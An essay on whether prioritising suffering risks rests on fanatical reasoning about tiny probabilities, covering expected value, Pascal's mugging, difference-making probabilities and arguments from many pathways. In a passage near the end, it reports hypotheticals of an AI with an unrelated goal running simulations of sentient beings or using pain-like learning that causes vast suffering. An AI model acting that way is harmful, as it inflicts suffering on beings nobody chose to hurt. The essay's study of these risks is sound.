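# Does the priority of suffering risks rest on tiny probabilities?

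## Suffering risks, expected value and the charge of fanaticism

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future containing vastly more suffering than all sentient beings on Earth have endured so far. The idea comes from ethical work on the very long-term future, which had mostly concerned human extinction. Since the mid-2010s, a small number of researchers have argued that preventing such futures should be one of the top priorities for anyone trying to do as much good as possible. Critics suspect that this argument depends on multiplying an enormous harm by a probability close to zero and getting a product that still outweighs every ordinary good cause. They add that the same reasoning would require us to give our money to any stranger who told a big enough lie about what was at stake.

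Writers define s-risks in two ways, and Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives both. On the absolute definition, an s-risk is an event that would cause astronomical suffering, vastly more than all the suffering in Earth's history. The relative definition, which Baumann takes from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), requires suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that one expects and could do something about.

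The two definitions can give different verdicts when the future is very large. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could contain more suffering than Earth has in its entire history, from ordinary illness and grief alone, while nearly everyone in it lived well. That future meets the absolute definition, but it meets the relative one only if its suffering is also large compared with what one expected anyway. An s-risk need not ruin the future as a whole under either definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Neither definition specifies how likely such events are, so their probability has to be argued separately.

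Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, distinguishes three ways suffering on this scale might come about. An agent might cause it deliberately, for instance by carrying out a threat made to force the other side to yield in an escalating war. It might be incidental, a by-product of some other aim, as it would be if researchers ran enormous numbers of simulations whose inhabitants could suffer, without anyone wanting them to. Or it might be natural, as it would be if many planets had wild animals that starve, sicken and eat one another as they do on Earth. Baumann worries least about the natural kind, since nobody has found any sign of life elsewhere. Factory farming causes suffering incidentally, but he does not count it as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. He offers these scenarios as informed guesses and thinks they may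 together make up only a small fraction of all s-risks.

### Expected value

Max Daniel, who has worked on s-risks himself, rejects the argument that s-risks should come first because they are by definition the worst risks. He points out in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* that a risk with a probability of zero, or one that nobody can reduce, deserves no effort however bad the outcome would be. We need a way to combine badness and probability.

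The standard way to rank options with uncertain outcomes is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly spare people 1,000 years of severe suffering. The second has a 1-in-100 chance of sparing them 1,000,000 years and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000 years. Anyone who ranks options by expected value will choose the second programme, even though it will probably fail.

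It can be reasonable to give up something important to guard against an unlikely harm. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a woman named Kayla who has a slight cough. It is very likely an allergy, but it might be COVID-19, so she stays away from her mother's birthday to protect her grandfather, who will be there. She gives up something of real moral importance, almost certainly for nothing, but most of us would still say she chose well.

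The problem arises when the probabilities get much smaller and the stakes much larger. If the second programme's chance of success falls by a factor of a million, to 1 in 100 million, and the stakes rise by the same factor, to a trillion years, the expected value is still 10,000 years and the ranking stays the same. We could repeat this step any number of times with the same result. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, notes that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value has the same expected value as 10²⁰ units for certain, and that treating the two as equivalent when making decisions is counter-intuitive.

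### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against always following expected value comes from a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, which gives a number too large to picture.

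Yudkowsky argues that we cannot dismiss the threat as too improbable to matter, because its size can grow much faster than its probability falls. On one influential account of how to assign probabilities before seeing the evidence, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that specifies it gets longer. But a very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can make his threat immeasurably bigger while making his story only slightly more complicated. If we multiply 3↑↑↑↑3 by a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, the result is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

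Several readers objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he *does* get the money, so the two possibilities cancel. But they cancel only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every other consideration. One commenter on the post observed that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Yudkowsky did not recommend paying, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality. He left the puzzle open, and raised it partly out of concern about AI systems that would follow the expected-value calculation to the letter where a person would dismiss the threat.

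*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. Raising the offer to 2,000 times the contents wouldn't persuade him, because the larger the sum, the less he believes that the man will, or even can, pay it. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. That single probability covers every offer, so the mugger can now promise enough to make the deal worthwhile. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected gain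 of 100 days against the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Someone who cares only about preventing suffering is just as vulnerable to Pascal's mugging as someone who wants to create a utopia. In the original version, the mugger threatens mass killing, and the victim pays to prevent it. This is easy to miss because Bostrom's well-known version is about gaining an enormous good.

Both versions differ from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God from which they take their name. The reward in the wager is infinite, so it has infinite expected value at any probability above zero. This invites the objection that there are many possible gods, including ones who reward only atheists, and if every option has infinite expected value, it is easy to argue that they all cancel out. That objection doesn't work when the stakes are finite, because one finite expected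 value can be larger than another. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite" for this reason. The distinction is sometimes lost. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, a defence of taking s-risks seriously, retells the mugging with an infinite payment, which turns it back into a version of the wager. S-risks as defined above involve astronomical but finite amounts of suffering, so the finite puzzle applies to them.

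Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic and the Seventh Dimension (where Bostrom's mugger says he comes from), which may seem to have little to do with serious charity. Balfour's mugger wants a pint of beer in a quiet pub, and his case relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act affects it. Some people argue for long-term priorities in an uncomfortably similar way.

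### Positive and negative fanaticism

Philosophers call the general principle behind these cases fanaticism. Russell states it in two forms. Positive fanaticism holds that for any finite good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that getting *y* with probability *p* is better than getting *x* for sure. Negative fanaticism is the counterpart for losses: for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* such that it is better to suffer *x* for sure than to face *y* with probability *p*. (Beckstead and Thomas, whose argument Russell examines, call the positive thesis "recklessness", and some authors accordingly speak of negative recklessness.)

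Negative fanaticism implies that for any sure loss and any tiny probability, some disaster is bad enough that a chance of it at that probability outweighs the loss. How bad the disaster must be depends on the probability, so a tiny chance of disaster does not always outweigh a sure loss. If we go by expected value and put no limit on how bad an outcome can be, a disaster of size *y* with probability *p* outweighs a sure loss of size *x* when *p* × *y* > *x*, or *y* > *x*/*p*. To outweigh a sure 1,000 years of severe suffering at odds of one in a trillion, a disaster must involve more than 10¹⁵ years of it. Accepting negative fanaticism does not settle whether any real s-risk is that large.

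The case for s-risks draws on the negative form. Russell calls it "natural, though not logically inevitable" that the two forms go together, because the goods used to support the positive form, such as huge happy populations or long ages of flourishing, have mirror images in huge suffering populations and ages of despair. One could break the symmetry by holding that goods eventually stop adding up while evils never do. Someone with that view would refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but would pay Yudkowsky's, who threatens harm.

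Either form combines two ideas. One is that outcomes can be good or bad without limit, and the other is that a minute chance of an extremely good or bad outcome can justify a large sacrifice. A person can therefore resist fanaticism in two ways. She can hold that value has limits, so that beyond some point additional victims make an outcome hardly any worse. Or she can accept that outcomes get worse without limit but deny that their probability-weighted badness should decide what to do, for example by treating very small probabilities as zero. Russell warns that we cannot always tell these two responses apart, because doing so requires a scale of value that makes sense independently of how we trade off risks, and some theories provide no such scale. He also points out that rejecting utilitarianism or expected value does not always avoid fanaticism.

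### The charge in premises

Russell's own example of reasoning that seems fanatical is an argument that Bostrom made in 2003, on which cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving a hundred thousand lives directly. Whoever made that trade would almost certainly let a hundred thousand people die for nothing. Put suffering in the place of extinction and we have the complaint against s-risks. Set out in steps, it runs:

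1. The case for giving s-risks priority depends on a tiny probability, either of astronomical suffering or of preventing it.
2. Only a fanatical rule allows a probability that tiny to settle the choice.
3. Fanatical rules are unacceptable.
4. So the case for giving s-risks priority fails.

The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject at least one premise, and one is enough.

Some defenders reject premise 3 and accept fanaticism because they think every alternative has consequences at least as hard to believe. Russell finds two prominent arguments of this kind unpersuasive as they stand, though he thinks versions with restricted premises survive. He says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

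Premise 2 is not true by definition. A rule is fanatical only if it lets an unlikely outcome decide the choice at *every* probability above zero, given high enough stakes. A person who ignores anything less likely than one in a trillion is not a fanatic, yet she can let a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe decide what she does. So premise 2 holds only for probabilities so small that every reasonable non-fanatical rule would disregard them, and the critic must mean the same thing by "tiny" in premise 1. If "tiny" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in 10²⁴, the argument is plausible because of probabilities at one end of that range, but its conclusion depends on those at the other.

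Most people who work on s-risks reject premise 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering all reply that astronomical suffering could arise in many ways, so the chance of at least one may be appreciable even if each is improbable. Daniel puts s-risks at "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. If they are right, the charge of fanaticism fails, but it doesn't follow that s-risks should take priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering itself asks only that they receive proportionate weight. Lewis instead questions what should count as tiny. He observes that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and concludes that risks at least that probable should raise no worry about Pascal's mugging.

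A critic can answer the first group, however, by appealing to the "either … or" in premise 1. Astronomical suffering might be fairly likely while the chance that any one donor or researcher prevents it is minute, and the critic can rest the charge on the second probability.

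## The probability of the catastrophe and the probability of making a difference

People accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging often reply that the catastrophe they want to prevent is quite likely. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) uses a story to explain why that reply fails. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) At the end of time, God will flip a coin that sends everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You put the chance that he can do it at "1 in a bajillion", and he reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says that it can't be one because the probability of hell is 50%, but that doesn't change the tiny probability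 that giving him your wallet would make a difference.

Most of us would keep the wallet. The baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if you do nothing, is one half. But the offer is a mugging because the difference probability, the probability that your own action decides whether the catastrophe happens, is one in a bajillion. As one participant in the online discussion noted, the story works just as well with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth instead of God.

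Another participant defended the original reply. He said that people who cite a high risk are usually debating what governments should do, and take it for granted that a government could greatly reduce the risk. Their argument then assumes, without saying so, that if the catastrophe is likely, the agent in question has a good chance of preventing it. That is plausible for the United States government, but far less so for a person deciding where to give $1,000.

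Thornley does not think that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He considers an individual's chance of averting catastrophe high enough that the work isn't one, partly because most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is a reason to think the chance isn't astronomically small, but it doesn't give us a figure, and people may have very little influence over someone four acquaintances away.

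Other readers asked whether voting, or looking for a breakthrough in cancer treatment, would also count as a mugging. One answered that neither is a good comparison, because voters help to keep democracy going even when no single vote changes the result, and cancer researchers make several meaningful breakthroughs every year, so each researcher has a decent chance of contributing to one. Someone else pointed out that every vote changes the totals, which politicians take into account when they set policy. On that view, a voter has a tiny effect on something very large rather than a tiny chance of a very large effect. Work on s-risks might also do some good even when it doesn't decide whether a catastrophe happens, but the charge of fanaticism is hardest to answer if the work does no such good.

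### An illustrative case

The numbers in this case are invented. They keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of any real risk.

Suppose a catastrophe would have a disvalue *D* of 10¹⁵ units, where a unit is one year of severe suffering, and the baseline risk *q* is 1 in 100. A donor can fund a programme that lowers this risk by *r* = 10⁻⁸, from 0.01 to 0.00999999. For the same money, she can instead fund a programme that is certain to prevent *B* = 10⁵ units.

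If she does nothing, the expected disvalue of the catastrophe is *q* × *D* = 10¹³ units. If she funds the first programme, it is (*q* − *r*) × *D*. The programme therefore reduces expected disvalue by *r* × *D* = 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁷ units. This is 100 times what the rival prevents, so the first programme has the higher expected value.

The two options have the same expected value when *r* × *D* = *B*, so the break-even reduction in risk is *B*/*D* = 10⁵/10¹⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. The programme has a higher expected value than the rival only if it lowers the risk by more than that.

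The comparison no longer includes the baseline risk *q*. Even if the catastrophe were as likely as tails in Thornley's story, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ would still be worth 10⁷ units. But *q* sets an upper limit on *r*, because a programme cannot remove more risk than there is. If the baseline risk were below 10⁻¹⁰, even a programme that eliminated it would be worth less than the rival.

The baseline risk also matters if we expect a programme to remove a certain *fraction* of the risk. The donor's programme removes a millionth of it. If the baseline risk were 1 in a million and the programme still removed a millionth, *r* would be 10⁻¹² and the rival would win. So a high baseline risk can support the case for acting, but only if we also have some reason to think the fraction isn't tiny.

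### The chance of making things worse

A commenter on Thornley's post thought that his story leaves out the chance of making things worse. The stranger in the alley will either make the coin land heads or do nothing. In AI safety, the commenter wrote, small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it, and most people in the field believe that some respected interventions raise the risk, though they disagree about which ones. The same could be true of work on s-risks. For instance, publicity about a possible threat might give someone the idea of making it.

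Let *a* be the probability that the programme averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and *c* the probability that it causes one that would not have happened. With the programme, the risk is *q* − *a* + *c*, so the net reduction *r* is *a* − *c*. The probability that the programme decides the matter one way or the other is *a* + *c*. Very different programmes can have the same net reduction:

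| Chance of averting (*a*) | Chance of causing (*c*) | Net reduction (*a* − *c*) | Difference probability (*a* + *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.00001 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | about 2 × 10⁻³ |

All three programmes have an expected value of 10⁷ units. A donor who funds the one in the top row will almost certainly achieve nothing. A donor who funds the one in the bottom row has about a 1-in-500 chance of deciding whether the catastrophe happens, which is not tiny, but she is almost as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it. If her estimate of *c* is too low by one part in 100,000, the benefit disappears, and if it is too low by more than that, the programme does more harm than good in expectation. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. She therefore doesn't know whether she is helping, and calling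 her a fanatic would miss that problem.

Two probabilities as large as one in a thousand are also very unlikely to differ by only 10⁻⁸. If success were 10% more likely than backfiring, *r* would be about 10⁻⁴ and the programme would be worth 10¹¹ units. If backfiring were 10% more likely than success, the programme would do about that much harm. When both probabilities are large, the donor most needs evidence about which is larger.

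### Many muggers

One answer to the original mugging is that the chances of doing good and of doing harm may cancel exactly. Yudkowsky rejected this answer because any difference between the two would decide the matter. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) defends a version of it in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue.

Their Pascal first tries to escape by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. The Mugger then introduces his Boss, who claims that for an offer of *x* days of bliss, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same. With that many promises, the expected value grows without limit. Pascal could make his probabilities fall faster, but he admits that his only reason would be to avoid paying.

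A stranger now joins them and says that one of the other figures in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the Mugger down. The Mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal finds it no less likely than the Mugger's own offer. The stranger explains that the Mugger tricked Pascal by drawing his attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. When we notice a new possibility, we may leave it out of the calculation, regardless of how small its probability is, if the opposite choice could lead to an equally likely and equally large one that we had overlooked.

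Hiller and Hasan reply to Yudkowsky that one side may in some objective sense be more likely, but Pascal has no reason to give either side the greater total expected value. If he had one, perhaps he should pay. They add that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, so the Mugger's request for it is evidence that he has no such powers. This is a good reason not to trust the Mugger, but the symmetry is harder to establish. The two sides cancel only if they are exactly equal, and having no reason to favour either is not the same as having a reason to think them exactly equal.

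Hiller and Hasan themselves point out that the cancelling has limits. A short drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the risk of harm. Or suppose the Mugger might knock Pascal out at any of quadrillions of instants. Each possibility is minute, but stepping back makes every one of them less likely and creates no matching danger, so Pascal steps back.

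If the many-muggers reply applied to the donor, *a* would equal *c*, so *r* would be zero and she should fund the rival. Whether it applies depends on what she knows about the programme. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most when we choose what to do. Going shopping on one day rather than another may change who is born centuries from now, but we have no idea whether for better or worse, so they accept that such effects cancel in expectation. A grant for safety research, however, has an intended effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than the opposite.

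That seems right for most work with a clear aim, and *a* must exceed *c* by only 10⁻¹⁰ for the programme to beat the rival. But the commenter's remark about AI safety still applies, because an intention to help is weak evidence when informed people disagree about which interventions backfire. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of the long-term risks in Balfour's version of the mugging are symmetrical, though they leave their reasons for another occasion.

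### One-in-a-million risks

Suppose the donor has good grounds for believing that the net reduction is 10⁻⁸. Is that too small to act on? Lewis supports his one-in-a-million benchmark with risks that people take seriously. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one per million flights. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Perhaps one in a million buildings collapses each year, or fewer, and engineers still inspect them. The probability that a "planet killer" asteroid will hit the Earth is around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per century, and astronomers have been looking for one for decades.

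These are baseline risks, so they don't directly show how small a difference is worth making. The probability that any one precaution makes a difference must be smaller still. Lewis says that a pilot who skipped the briefing would probably manage if an engine failed, yet we admire pilots who never skip it. This strengthens his comparison, because we approve of precautions whose probability of making a difference is far below one in a million.

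His voting example concerns the probability of making a difference. By one estimate, the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with *n* voters is *k*/*n*, where *k* is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, the chance is below one in a million, so anyone who dismissed such chances could never justify voting in a large election by its effect on the result.

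Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, made the same point using the same probability as the donor's. On one estimate, the chance that one vote would decide an American presidential election was 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. There were 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the benefit his victory would bring the average American. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half the burden of going to vote. Parfit thought one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that the benefit was this large.

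Parfit granted that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person. But most of us would think a nuclear engineer reckless for ignoring the same chance of killing a million people. People sometimes argue that a benefit too small to perceive is no benefit at all. Parfit found this claim plausible, though he rejected it, but he saw nothing plausible in the claim that a very tiny chance is no chance at all.

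The programme's 10⁻⁸ chance of mattering falls between Lewis's clear cases. It is a hundredth of his benchmark and a hundred times the 10⁻¹⁰ that he calls "reasonably pascalian". *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) arrives at a similar range using stochastic dominance, a rule weaker than expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Because we are already very uncertain about how much value the world contains whatever we do, this rule can require an aggregative consequentialist, someone who judges acts by the total good they produce, to take a long shot with the higher expected value. It can do so if the long shot raises the probability of an astronomical gain, such as 10⁵² future lives, by more than about 10⁻⁹. The result offers no such support at 10⁻³⁰. The donor's stakes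 are much smaller than 10⁵² lives, so the result doesn't apply directly to her, but it is a reason not to treat all probabilities that look absurdly small alike.

Lewis accepts that airlines may overspend on safety and that asteroid hunters might do more good elsewhere. If so, he says, ordinary cost-benefit calculations are enough to show it, without ruling out their work in principle.

### One donor or a whole movement

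Lewis noticed that anyone can make a probability look negligible by dividing the action into small enough parts. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. The lifetime risk for someone who never looks is far higher. We can divide efforts to prevent a catastrophe in the same way, by donor, grant or dollar.

Greaves and MacAskill prefer to consider society as a whole. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride or a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, though either journey carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They think society has a better chance than that of improving the far future, and suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut the risk of a catastrophe from AI by at least 1 in 100,000.

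The same estimate gives a much smaller probability for a donor with $10,000. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk that AI causes human extinction this century, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. Since $10,000 is one part in 100,000 of that sum, it buys a reduction of 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen's figures for $10,000 are 1 in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroid detection. These figures concern extinction and don't carry over directly to s-risks, but they show that a reduction can look respectable or negligible depending on whether we consider the full $1 billion or one donor's share.

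Kosonen argues that even people who ignore very small probabilities should consider the group. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and we have many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If we judge them one at a time, we launch none of them, although launching them all would almost certainly save us. The donor's case has the same structure. If 100,000 donors each have a programme like hers and the reductions add up, together they could lower the risk by 10⁻³, from 1 in 100 to 9 in 1,000, which is worth 10¹² units. If each dismisses her own 10⁻⁸ as too small and funds the rival instead, together they prevent 10¹⁰ units.

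One reader of the summary asked why a utilitarian should care about the group's probability. Each donor controls only her own money and cannot choose for everyone to give. She might follow whatever procedure would have the best results if everyone followed it, but she cannot control whether others do. Or she might accept evidential decision theory, on which her choice counts partly as evidence of what people who think like her will do. The reader took this seriously but doubted that it would make enough difference unless the universe contains vast numbers of similar agents.

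The comparison with seat belts is also weaker than it looks. A driver who ignores the risk on every journey builds up a serious risk through her own choices, whereas one person's lifetime of donations may never have an appreciable effect on a global catastrophe. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. If it includes the people creating the danger, the group could remove much of the risk just by stopping.

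Someone who follows expected value can ignore this dispute, because a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹⁵ units is worth 10⁷ units whether or not other people give. But someone who sets tiny probabilities aside has to decide whether her probability is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻³, and her verdict on s-risks may depend on the answer. A government or a large foundation has less difficulty, since it can achieve much of the larger reduction in risk on its own.

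### Muggings and other long shots

So far we have distinguished a mugging from other long shots only by how improbable success is. Some writers think the evidence for the probability matters too. One commenter on Lewis's post suggested that a tiny probability is acceptable if solid evidence supports it. Astronomical records might support a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction with a new asteroid-tracking programme, whereas we more or less make up the mugger's probability, and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that this matters but preferred to adjust the probability itself. He thinks a donor who distrusts the estimate of 10⁻⁸ should reduce it, by a factor of ten or a hundred if necessary, and then take the result at face value. If the donor reduces it by a factor of a hundred, the programme only breaks even with the rival.

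In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers that he stipulates have the same expected value. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, and he thinks many people would do the same.

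Kaczmarek says the difference lies in how much of our picture of the world would have to be wrong for each outcome to happen. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it fits what we know about weather, just as ten heads in a row fits what we know about coins. The spell could work only if we were badly mistaken about how the world works. He proposes that we may ignore an outcome if it occurs only in models of the world that we barely believe and that together have only a tiny share of our confidence. An earlier version of his rule considered only how far an outcome departs from our picture of the world. He gave it up because it would let us switch on a device that destroys the world if one respectable theory of physics is true and does nothing if an equally respectable rival is true.

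The donor does better on this test than the man in Thornley's alley. Hell has a probability of one half in Thornley's story, but we would have to believe something fantastic to think the stranger controls God's coin. The donor's programme might work through research or persuasion, which requires nothing fantastic. The catastrophe must also be possible in some model she takes seriously, and a baseline risk of 1 in 100 means she gives such models at least that much credence. So the baseline risk, which dropped out of the expected-value comparison, does matter on Kaczmarek's account, though it does not make up for a fantastic story about how one's money would help.

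## The case that the probability of astronomical suffering is not negligible

The donor's baseline risk of 1 in 100 was only an illustration. Real s-risks might be that likely or far less likely. Most people who think their probability is appreciable argue for this without giving a figure.

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives four reasons to think that the probability of astronomical suffering is not negligible. Such suffering could come about in many separate ways. The mechanisms that would produce it have already produced suffering on a large scale. New technology keeps adding to our power to cause harm, and future populations could be enormous. The Center accepts that we cannot calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, but concludes that it seems unreasonable to treat it as low enough to neglect. It doesn't set a threshold for neglect, because it thinks a cut-off at one in a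 million, a billion or a trillion would be somewhat arbitrary.

We can sometimes tell that one quantity is larger than another without measuring either, as when we see that a church is taller than the house beside it. But this works only when the gap is large, so we need to know how much each of the four reasons raises the probability.

### Many separate pathways

The Center calls s-risks disjunctive, meaning that any one of several pathways could bring about astronomical suffering. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, the industrial exploitation of animals and authoritarian control would still be dangerous.

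How much this helps depends on how likely the pathways are and how they are connected. Suppose there are ten, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, so the chance of at least one is about 1 in 100. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. The table gives these two cases and three others, all with invented numbers.

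| Probability of each pathway | How the ten pathways are connected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Independent | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All happen or none does | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All need a condition with a 1-in-500 chance; if it holds, each has an even chance | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in a billion | Independent | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 for one, 1 in a billion for nine | Independent | about 1 in 1,000 |

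The Center writes that even if each pathway is highly improbable, the combined chance is significantly higher. For the ten one-in-a-billion pathways, the combined chance is indeed ten times higher, but at one in 100 million it is still only a hundredth of Lewis's benchmark. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take about a million independent pathways of that kind. In the bottom row, nine of the ten pathways could be impossible without affecting the result. Someone who wants to show that s-risks are not negligible should therefore look for one pathway with a respectable probability, since adding more outlandish ones hardly raises the combined chance.

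Real pathways probably share conditions, as in the third row. Suffering can exceed everything in Earth's history many times over only if far more beings can suffer or they suffer for a very long time. In most scenarios, the larger numbers come from settling other planets or creating artificial minds. If neither is possible, many pathways are ruled out at once, and together those pathways cannot be more probable than the conditions they share. *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann 2020) points out that even a future confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings, so settling other planets may not be necessary.

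Connections between pathways also affect how bad an s-risk would be. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares the risk factors for s-risks to those for disease, and suggests that these factors make one another much worse, so the worst s-risks plausibly occur where several coincide. If ten pathways each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that all of them happen is 10⁻³⁰ if they are independent, but 1 in 1,000 if they only happen together. So the more connected the pathways are, the less likely any s-risk is, but the more likely it is that an s-risk involves several of them.

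Some pathways to astronomical suffering may not have occurred to anyone. Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023) repeats an example from Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, that the ancient Greeks could not have conceived of nuclear war. *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) notes that people who bet on specific bad scenarios often overlook the unknown ones. Unknown pathways are a reason to put the total probability above the sum for the pathways we can list. We don't know how far above, and future people may also find safeguards that we cannot conceive of.

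### Familiar mechanisms, technology and population

To argue that at least some of the pathways are not outlandish, the Center cites precedents for each of Baumann's three kinds of s-risk. Tyrants and terrorists have caused great suffering deliberately. Factory farming and the collateral damage of war have caused it through expedience and indifference, and nature has caused it for aeons.

These precedents help with an objection that Daniel considers in the talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). A universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that it may seem possible only if someone aimed for it, and hardly anyone would. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose goal is to create suffering, but he thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The first artificial beings that can suffer might be unable to communicate,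 and people might create huge numbers of them and hurt them without noticing. An AI with an unrelated goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might run simulations with sentient inhabitants to learn more about paperclip production. It might also use worker programs that learn from something like pain, as we learn not to touch a hot plate. Finally, Daniel says that most wars are not due to evil intent, and agents competing for resources might likewise cause suffering to gain an advantage even if all of them would prefer a world without it.

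This is a good answer to the objection about intent, but it is less informative about scale. An s-risk by definition involves more suffering than has existed on Earth so far, so history can contain many examples of the mechanisms but none of the result. Daniel replies that we judge an event's probability partly by how easily we can recall a similar one, so we tend to underestimate events without precedent. This is a reason to distrust a low estimate, but it doesn't establish the right one, and other biases have the opposite effect. Baumann warns that a plausible story about the far future can lead us to treat each of its assumptions as nearly certain, when we should be adding up the uncertainty.

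The Center argues that new technology and larger populations could lead to far more suffering than we know today. It says that a century ago people had neither the tools nor the imagination to produce suffering on a cosmic scale, but that we may now be close to creating artificial minds and settling beyond Earth. According to Rozas, Baumann adds that artificial sentient beings might be cheap and profitable to make. Experiments on astronomical numbers of them could be the most reliable way to get accurate results in some sciences. If technology developed faster than people's moral concern, the consequences could be catastrophic.

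However, the Center grants that technology widens the range of possible outcomes "for both good and ill", and we cannot infer from a wider range alone how likely the bad outcomes are. Baumann lists several grounds for optimism: better technology may let people get what they want without causing suffering, far more people try to do good than to do harm, and the world has been improving by many measures. Cultured meat might even make factory farming obsolete within a century, though he thinks this is far from certain. He considers all of this weak evidence, given how little we know about the future, and sees the rapid growth of factory farming in recent decades as a possible blueprint for what could happen to artificial minds. Both trends are real, and which is the better guide depends largely on whether people will care about beings who cannot speak for themselves. Their record on this so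 far is poor.

A large population raises the probability more directly. The Center points out that a disaster could then cause astronomical suffering even if it affected only a tiny fraction of individuals. In the earlier example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, one being in 10 billion is unhappy. At that rate, we would expect less than one unhappy person among the about 8 billion alive today. If civilisation ever becomes that large, it will have to be almost perfect to avoid an s-risk.

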